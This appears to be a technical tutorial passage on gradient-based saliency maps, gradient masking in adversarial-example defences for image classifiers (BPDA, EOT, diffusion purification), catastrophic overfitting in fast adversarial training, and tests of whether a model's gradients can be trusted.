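1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked fraction with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

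If a ranking is good, deleting its top-ranked pixels should remove information the new network needs and leave it with low accuracy. A ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. When the researchers deleted 90% of the pixels at random as a control, the same network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the original network not having been trained on such pictures, rather than from lost information.

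They tested several rankings on ImageNet and on two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). Some of these combine the gradient maps of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. With the top 90% of pixels removed, accuracy after retraining was:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
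| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

By this measure, the gradient did worse than a random ranking. But Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed values, so the pixels that remained were those with the most negative derivatives. Saliency maps usually show absolute values. When they squared the derivatives first, which gives the same order as absolute values, the gradient did slightly better than random.

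Cai and colleagues explain why the sign of a pixel's score matters so much. The stroke that makes up a 1 also appears in a 7, where it often scores negatively because it is evidence for the wrong class. The test deletes the stroke from pictures of 1s, where it scores positively, and leaves it in pictures of 7s, so a retrained network can learn that the stroke means 7. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that a later test called ROAD, which fills in the gaps instead of retraining, showed that the shape of the deleted area also reveals the class.

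As a remedy, Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest. With a tenth of the pixels kept, the accuracy of retrained networks (higher is now better) was:

| Ranking | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Gradient | 94.4% | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 97.3% | 83.5% | 62.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |

The gradient beat chance on two of the three datasets. Integrated gradients have an advantage in this test because their baseline is the value that replaces deleted pixels. In another version, Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score, deleted the top 90% and retrained only the last layer. Deleting pixels by the gradient's ranking lowered accuracy more than random deletion did on MNIST (22.1% against 32.9%) and STL-10 (13.2% against 15.3%), but not on CIFAR-10 (20.0% against 19.1%).

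The advantage of integrated gradients does not hold for every network. On an ImageNet Swin Transformer, Cai and colleagues could hardly distinguish the method's pixel ranking from a random one. They suspect that the cause is a long saturated stretch of the path or interactions between pixels, as in $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. Adding noise to the points on the path restored the method's performance.

### Pixels where evidence could appear

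Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested absolute gradients more directly. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest absolute derivatives of the predicted class's logit, and another on the same number of pixels with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on low-gradient pixels was more accurate whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For adversarially trained ResNets, the network trained on high-gradient pixels was more accurate, and the gap was wider when the adversarial training allowed larger perturbations.

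This seems to contradict Hooker and colleagues, who found that squared gradients did slightly better than chance. The two results could both be true if the highest-ranked pixels and the lowest-ranked pixels are each less informative than pixels chosen at random from across the image. The experiments also used different datasets, and in both, a retrained network could have learned from the shape of the gaps.

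Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the relevant pixels in advance. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always holds the same meaningless pattern of lines. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the meaningless block changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradients still highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient also marks places where the evidence appears in other pictures, and called this feature leakage.

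In a simplified version of the problem, each input has ten values. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin while its gradient is equal in size at the first five positions and zero at the other five. In their experiments, trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved this way.

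Such a gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. Putting a small value in any of the five places does shift the output, because evidence could appear there. The gradient is misleading only if it is read as showing where the evidence is in this particular input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would pick out the right place, since all the other values already equal the baseline. This reasoning does not apply to BlockMNIST, because the meaningless block is not blank.

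Adversarially trained networks did single out the one non-zero value. Shah and colleagues did not settle why. One plausible reason is that a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 per value must respond very little to a faint signal in an empty place, so its derivative there is small.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Raw gradient maps of ordinary networks look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for one pixel while gradually adding a small random perturbation to a photograph. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Training does little to make derivatives vary smoothly.

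Their remedy is to average the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \eta_k)$$

where each $\eta_k$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. They found that a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave good pictures, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that, if the signs are kept, the average over enough noisy copies is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose output at $x$ is the average of $F$ over noisy versions of $x$. For $f$ at $x = 2$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the smoothed derivative is 0.16 instead of 0, because 16% of the noisy inputs fall below 1, where the slope is 1. Smoothing can therefore reveal an effect that saturation hides. But noise of 10% means a standard deviation of about 25 gray levels, so the map describes average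 behaviour over a wide neighbourhood. It is a worse guide than the raw gradient to how the original classifier responds to a tiny change in the input.

Backpropagation computes derivatives exactly apart from rounding, so the speckle accurately shows how the output responds to tiny changes. It is still unclear whether the speckle reflects what the network has learned. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces it to the sharp bends in ReLU networks, which produce fine-grained variation in the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features or reflects a limit of the method.

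Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that the fluctuations are informative. The mean of the squared derivatives equals the square of their mean plus their variance, and for many images the mean was small. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad therefore rank pixels mainly by how much the derivative fluctuates nearby, and both did far better than chance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the fluctuations away, did worst in the table. Part of the gap may come from the shape of the removed regions, because the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels that a network can fill in from their neighbours.

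### Clean maps from robust models

Adversarially trained networks give much cleaner maps without averaging. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives this from the small-budget approximation, in which training against a limit on the largest pixel change amounts to a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. Shrinking a derivative by a given amount lowers this penalty equally whether the derivative is large or small. Training therefore pushes a derivative to zero unless it helps classification enough, which leaves a few bright pixels on a dark background.

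Sparsity alone would not make the bright pixels trace the object. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) argues that robust models are less sensitive to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that keep it realistic. Their gradients then point mostly along realistic changes, which look meaningful to people. The paper found this pattern in models trained with gradient penalties, random noise or PGD. The closer a model came to the pattern, the more its gradients resembled those of generative models, which learn what images look like. The paper also found that models can be excessively robust, so more robustness does not always improve the maps.

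A clean map can still be wrong. Multiplying derivatives by pixel values makes a map sharper, but *SmoothGrad* warns that the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the derivatives have none. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, produces especially crisp outlines. But Shah and colleagues cite earlier checks in which its maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights or the training labels, so the outlines cannot have depended much on what the network had learned. Raw gradients passed those checks, although their maps are speckled.

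The evidence that clean maps show important pixels is better for robust models, because in BlockMNIST their maps marked the block that decided the class. But these maps describe only the robust model. An ordinary network trained on the same photographs may rely on other pixels, and it remains sensitive to small changes that the robust model has learned to ignore.

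## Gradient masking by design and by training

Suppose a model rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and then multiplies it by 5. Its output stays at 2.0 for inputs from 0.35 to 0.45, then jumps to 2.5 and stays there until 0.55. The derivative is zero between jumps and undefined at each jump. Yet raising the input from 0.449 to 0.451 raises the output by 0.5, which is 50 times as much as without the rounding, so a small gradient doesn't prove that a model is insensitive to small changes. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ also has a derivative of zero at $x = 2$, but small changes there have no effect, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the derivative alone.

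Engineers round the internal values of some networks to a few levels to save memory and computation. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that such a network can look resistant to gradient attacks because rounding is a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by computing adversarial examples on a smooth, full-precision network and using them on the rounded one.

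A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't help to find them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference on machine learning, most of them presented as robust to an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which were of three kinds: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

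### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or is wrong, either because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative or because of numerical error, as in defensive distillation. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, is a step function by design. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. Its creators wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They tested it with an attack designed for the encoded values and reported that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 80% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to eight gray levels.

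Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the defence exactly as it is. The backward pass replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth stand-in. If the defence is a preprocessing step $g$ that changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged, which gives

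$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \ \text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

In the staircase model, the stand-in gives a derivative of 5 everywhere. An attacker who starts at 0.425 and moves up by 0.01 at a time sees no change after two steps, but the third step crosses 0.45 and raises the output by 0.5. The stand-in gives the wrong size for each of these effects, but it still guides the search in the right direction. The forward pass still has to be exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, some attacks became many times less effective and others failed completely.

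To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that an adversarially trained network kept without the encoding. They attribute the difference to the encoded network having been trained only against the weaker attack.

Another defence transformed the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing its number of colours or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. The best versions had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The attack reduced this to 0% by using BPDA, along with averaging when the transformation was random.

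### Random defences

If a classifier makes random choices each time it runs, the gradient from one run applies only to that run. One defence enlarged each 299 by 299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels per side, then placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame padded with zeros. A perturbation computed for one size and position may have little effect at another.

The attacker's real target is the average output over the random choices. Let $t$ be a transformation drawn at random. Then

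$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

so averaging the gradients from many runs gives an estimate of the gradient of the average. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose a pixel's derivative varies between runs like draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single run gives the correct sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 runs gives it 85% of the time, and an average of 100 runs almost always.

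The resizing defence kept 32.8% accuracy in its creators' own test, which used an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions. They called an attack on a much larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT over the whole distribution of sizes and positions and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten runs.

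Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in each layer of the network. The paper that introduced it tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with more steps and averaged ten gradients at each step. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made some gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% while changing each pixel by at most eight gray levels.

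### Long chains of computation

If a defence repeats an operation 100 times and each repetition multiplies the derivative by 0.8, backpropagation through the whole chain shrinks the gradient to $2 \times 10^{-10}$ of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 makes it about 80 million times larger. Neither gradient is much use to an attacker, but the classifier may still be as easy to fool as it was without the defence.

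PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both purify an image before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ruled out an attack through the whole procedure because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the purification step and reduced accuracy to 9%.

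The other remedy is to rewrite the computation so that the gradient no longer passes through the purifier $g$. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and then searches over $z$ instead of the pixels. The output $f(g(h(z)))$ then simplifies to $f(h(z))$.

Defense-GAN suits this approach because it replaces each image with the closest one its image generator can produce, and the generator can serve as $h$. Athalye and colleagues found generator images that were close to real digits but that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect purifier would return these images unchanged, but Defense-GAN finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors made the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

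The results for all nine defences were:

| Defence | Source of the masking | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
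| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budget was eight gray levels for most rows and about four for cascade adversarial training. For image transformations and Defense-GAN, the budget limited the Euclidean length of the change. The table shows three of the defences without adversarial training, although they can be combined with it.

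Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven masking defences as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. Two of the defending teams replied. One said it had meant local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input relates to its neighbours, as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defence. The other, which had proposed the image transformations, thought that rebuilding images from patches might hold up better against an attacker who didn't know the exact process. Neither team disputed the measured accuracies in its reply. The 47% for adversarial training is an upper limit on its true robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it.

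### Diffusion purification and misleading scores

Later purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to the input, uses the diffusion model to remove it and classifies the result. The gradient is therefore random and comes from a long computation, so an attack has to deal with both problems.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, reports that earlier evaluations of the defence used approximate or incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps and too few random draws. It adds that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues released DiffBreak, a toolkit that differentiates through the steps correctly, and found that the apparent robustness collapsed. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with another framework, DiffHammer.

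The number of draws matters for counting successes as well as for computing gradients. If an altered image fools a random classifier in 10% of runs, it will usually fail in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies removes this weakness, but according to Talluri, the versions with majority voting collapsed too.

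Some defenders now mask gradients openly, for a narrower purpose. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, consider attackers who can't see inside a model but can submit images and read the probabilities it returns. Such an attacker estimates slopes from differences between the returned scores. The defence replaces the true probabilities with slightly different ones that keep the same top label. It chooses them so that the slope an attacker would infer, $\nabla \tilde f$, points as far as possible away from the true one, $\nabla f$:

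$$\min_{\tilde p} \ \nabla f \cdot \nabla \tilde f \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le \xi$$

where $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the true and returned probabilities and $\xi$ limits the difference between them. This is possible because two functions can have almost the same values and very different gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret's rapid oscillation showed. Unlike added noise, the distortion doesn't average out over repeated queries.

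Javeri and colleagues aim to raise the number of queries an attack needs. They report lower success rates for four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The underlying classifier is unchanged, so all its adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can avoid the distorted scores by using only the labels or by computing adversarial examples on another network.

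### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can mask gradients unintentionally. The best-documented case comes from attempts to speed up adversarial training by using one gradient step per image instead of several. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from the fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation limit of eight gray levels. The network correctly labelled 85.18% of unaltered images, but 0.00% under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

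The collapse is sudden. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a similar network through training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Its accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so that measure alone would have suggested a great improvement. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under the single-step attack.

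A simple curve shows how both numbers can be correct. Suppose that, along the direction of the gradient's signs, the loss after a change of $t$ gray levels is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = 0.1 + 1.2t - 0.15t^2$$

The loss at the image is 0.1 and its slope is 1.2 per gray level, so the first-order prediction for a full step of eight gray levels is a loss of 9.7. The true loss after that step is still 0.1, and the label is correct. At four gray levels the loss is 2.5, which is above log 10 and so guarantees a wrong label if there are ten classes. The single-step attack misses these adversarial examples, but an attack with smaller steps finds them.

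Single-step training can produce such a curve because it minimizes the loss only at the end of the step. It can do this by keeping the loss low throughout the budget, which is what the designer wants, or by letting the loss rise and then fall again by the end of the step. *SORA* shows the second outcome in a network trained at eight gray levels. The network's accuracy under the single-step attack dropped sharply when the step was two gray levels long, but was high at six.

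Once this happens, the training examples are no longer harmful, so the network effectively trains on clean images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's weights every 100 batches and found that, between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the single-step and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The gradient at the image had therefore become useless as a guide to direction as well as distance.

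The weaker multi-step attacks failed too. Measured robust accuracy rose to 86% under PGD with three steps of two gray levels, while accuracy under the ten-step version collapsed.

The problem also occurs without the sign method and in small networks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reported the same collapse when training on single steps of DeepFool. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter was enough to make the output highly nonlinear near the image.

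### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues found that starting each step from a random point within the budget, instead of from the image, raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. A slightly longer step of ten gray levels raised it to 46.06%, but the collapse returned with a step of 16. Stopping training before the collapse gave 38.86%. They thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied.

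Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed that a random start helps by adding variety to the training examples. They trained a network on PGD examples without that variety, in which every pixel moved up or down by exactly the full budget. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argued that a random start helps by making the total change shorter, because some pixels start on one side of their range and move back across it. The first-order prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a random start, a step of ten gray levels produces a change with about the same average Euclidean length as a plain step of seven. Training with plain steps of seven gave 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% for the random start, while plain steps of eight gave 36.35%. All three networks used early stopping.

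If this account is right, the problem should still occur with a random start, but only at larger budgets, and that is what they found. Without early stopping, a random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from six gray levels to nine, and robust accuracy was 0% at ten.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another reason why random starts help, which is that they let a network recover from a collapse that has begun. In the paper's test, training without random starts also worked when it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse appeared. The two explanations are compatible, since shorter steps could make collapses rarer and random starts could make them easier to reverse.

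### Remedies

If the cause is a gradient that changes direction within the budget, training can penalise that change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average of

$$\cos\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x),\ \nabla \mathcal{L}(x+\eta)\big)$$

over images $x$ and random changes $\eta$ within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the gradients are unrelated. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards high alignment. It prevented the collapse even at budgets where random starts failed, and came close to the robustness of ten-step PGD training. ELLE, published in 2024, also penalises departures from local linearity.

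Pan compares these methods with others under one protocol. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at eight gray levels, with the standard deviation between training runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step from the image | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| Single step, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
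| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |
| Multi-step | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

The protocol keeps the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so even plain single-step training scores above zero. ELLE's very wide spread on CIFAR-10 suggests that some runs collapsed and others did well, but on Tiny ImageNet it was stable and beat GradAlign.

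*SORA*'s own remedy is to choose the length of the step from the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient before a step of length $\alpha$ along the signs of $g$, and $g'$ the gradient after it. The slope along the step starts at $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute derivatives, and ends at $\mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot g'$. The ratio of the two is

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

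If the loss is quadratic along the step, its slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero after a distance of $\alpha/(1-v)$, which is where the loss peaks. In the example above, the slope goes from 1.2 to −1.2 over eight gray levels, so $v = -1$ and the peak is at 8/2 = 4 gray levels.

*SORA* uses a fixed numerator of 0.02 and caps the result at twice the budget. A ratio of 0.5 gives a step of about 10 gray levels, and a ratio of −1 gives 2.6. The method then picks a random step between zero and this length for each pixel value. The extra computation is negligible because training already computes both gradients and SORA applies the result to the next batch. A drop in the cosine between the two gradients also gives early warning. In one run, the drop began about 50 batches before the single-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

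SORA's advantage was greatest on PathMNIST, a set of images of human tissue. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54%, while two earlier single-step methods, both designed to prevent the collapse, had 1.90% and 1.89%. The lead was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where SORA had 18.56% and the other two had 15.52% and 17.18%. Removing the rule for the step length cut accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%. But the rule can't explain much on CIFAR-10, because SORA chose the longest permitted step almost all the time there after the first few batches. ELLE also stayed robust on the harder datasets, but needed considerably more computation or memory.

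### What makes the collapse persist

Strong curvature explains why the single-step attack fails, but not why training doesn't undo the damage. Pan compared the network's current weights with their running average, which training programs often keep and which changes more slowly. The averaged network stayed robust, at 44% to 46% under ten-step PGD, while the current network collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the training loss is almost flat along this line, training doesn't move the weights back.

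Pan's method resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops more than eight percentage points below its best value. It combines this with a training loss that keeps the logits for the original and altered images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The evidence for the reset is limited, because it was triggered in only one of those four runs and never on the other two datasets. In that one run it seems to have been decisive. With a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the reset came one epoch later and the network ended with a robust accuracy of 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

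*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a different cause. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training images so that the network learns to react to it and not to the rest of the picture. The paper argues that single-step perturbations can act as such a trigger, which the network learns to recognise instead of becoming robust. This would explain why accuracy on images altered by the single-step attack can exceed accuracy on unaltered ones. Pan's account could also be true, since it concerns why the training loss doesn't correct what the network learns.

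### Masking in other kinds of training

Multi-step training can also mask gradients. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the predictions on the original and altered images. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that TRADES can mask gradients, making a network look more robust than it is. Whether this happens depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. Their proposed remedies include adding Gaussian noise to the training images. The measured robustness of a TRADES network therefore needs checking against strong attacks, even though the method itself is sound.

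Differentially private training, which limits what a network can reveal about any single training example, can have the same side effect. It caps the length of each example's weight gradient at $C$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$. Earlier researchers had found that some settings seemed to make networks more robust as well as more private. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) repeated the experiment on MNIST with two small convolutional networks in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*.

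Boenisch and colleagues attacked private versions of two networks. In one, with $C = 10$ and $\sigma$ = 2 or 3, PGD's success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, although each pixel could change by 0.3. In the other, LeNet, the same settings produced no plateau, and every private version was easier to fool than the ordinary one. The researchers also used an attack that needs only the predicted label, and adversarial examples computed on other networks. They concluded that the apparent gain in robustness came from gradient masking, and that private networks tended to be less robust than ordinary ones.

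### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A more recent case concerns classifiers trained by trial and error. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, had a network guess a label for each image and rewarded it when the guess was correct. In half of the cases it guessed completely at random, to encourage exploration. They compared the result with a network of the same design trained on cross-entropy in the usual way, and with adversarially trained versions of both. The accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 were:

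| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.00 | 55.77 | 4.96 | 48.63 |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42 | 16.71 | 24.87 | 36.27 |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 11.6 | 11.96 | 19.55 | 32.41 |
| Examples from the ordinary network | 5.81 | 8.29 | 9.53 | 30.88 |

For plain reinforcement learning, the gain of 51 percentage points under PGD almost disappears under every other attack. The adversarial examples were there all along, and PGD couldn't find them. The gradients weren't useless either, since AutoAttack's version of PGD also follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss but adjusts its step size as it goes. (The rows use different budgets, so the comparison that matters is between networks within a row.)

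Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the direction of the gradient. On unaltered images, the average gradient was only 10% shorter than in the ordinary network. But during the PGD attack, the cosine between gradients at successive steps was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 in the ordinary network, so each step partly undid the one before. The gradients during the attack were also only about a sixth as long. Zou and colleagues attribute both effects to the random guesses during training, which make the weight updates noisier.

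They accept that reinforcement learning alone does not remove adversarial examples. They argue that it complements adversarial training because it makes adversarial examples harder to find, while adversarial training makes them rarer. The right-hand column partly supports this. The combined network did better even against Square Attack and against adversarial examples from another network. Neither attack uses the combined network's gradients, so masking can't be the whole explanation.

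The combined network's gradients also still appear to be masked. In the transfer test, its accuracy was 46.91% on PGD examples computed on the network itself, but only 22.56% on examples computed on the adversarially trained ordinary network. An attacker with full access to the combined network therefore did worse using its gradients than using those of a different network.

The comparison may also overstate the combined method's advantage. The adversarially trained network had seen only single-step examples with perturbations of only three gray levels, and it was no more robust than an ordinary network under the 250-step attack, so it isn't a strong example of adversarial training. Zou and colleagues note that the lead narrows on harder datasets under some attacks, and that they did not try an attack designed for networks trained this way. It remains unclear how much of the lead is real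 robustness.

### Defences whose gradients are in dispute

Since 2018, papers proposing defences have often included evidence that the defence does not mask gradients. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence with a random component, compared the derivatives of the loss with the measured effect of small steps in random directions. It used a stand-in for the defence on the backward pass and averaged over the defence's random choices. The derivatives closely matched the measured effects, and the gradients had a typical length of 1.67, so they had not vanished.

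This is good evidence against a staircase but weak evidence about curvature. The longest step tested had a Euclidean length of 0.01, which for a 224 by 224 colour photograph averages less than a hundredth of a gray level per pixel value. A network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting could pass the same test, because its gradients are exact at the image and fail only over the distances that attacks cover.

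*Fluently Lying* (2026) makes a different argument, about an object detector built from spiking neurons, which send pulses instead of continuous values. A pulse is a jump, as in the staircase, so gradient masking is an obvious suspicion. The paper replies that masked models usually resist direct attacks better than examples computed on other models, and this detector does the opposite. Examples from other models had almost no effect, while direct attacks had a strong effect that grew with the number of steps. This shows that the gradients carry information. But examples from ordinary networks might fail because spiking networks work so differently, and the researchers had not yet tried the full AutoAttack or any attack that relies on queries alone. A search without gradients might still do more damage than the direct attacks did.

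## How to check whether a gradient can be trusted

Anyone who can run a model can test its gradients. The tests that need the least computation compare the gradient's predictions with the model's actual output, or compare the gradient with those at nearby inputs. Comparing several attacks takes more computation, and proving how much the output can change when the input changes by up to a set amount usually takes the most.

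### Predicted and measured changes

For one image, the most direct test goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin.
2. Pick the 50 pixel values with the largest predicted effects and another 50 at random.
3. Change each value alone by 1, 4, 16 and 64 gray levels in the direction that should lower the margin, as far as the pixel range allows, and record the new margin.
4. At each step size, compare the predicted falls with the measured ones, separately for the two groups.

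This takes one backward pass and about 400 runs of the classifier, which a graphics processor can do in a few batches. The comparison needs two numbers, because a gradient can get the order of the effects right and their size wrong, or the reverse. A rank correlation is 1 if the predicted order is correct, about 0 if it is unrelated to the true order and −1 if it is reversed. The ratio of measured to predicted change tests the size. Suppose two classifiers have the same predictions for three pixels:

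| | Predicted fall | Measured, classifier P | Measured, classifier Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Second pixel | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Third pixel | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −0.5 |

P's gradient is good enough for choosing pixels, but DeepFool's first step would cover only half the distance it should. Q's gradient predicts each size to within 8% but gets the order wrong, which can easily happen when predictions are nearly equal. The top 50 predictions may be close together, so the random group is a fairer test of the overall ranking. The top group still needs its own test because the largest predictions can be the least accurate, as they were on two robust ImageNet models.

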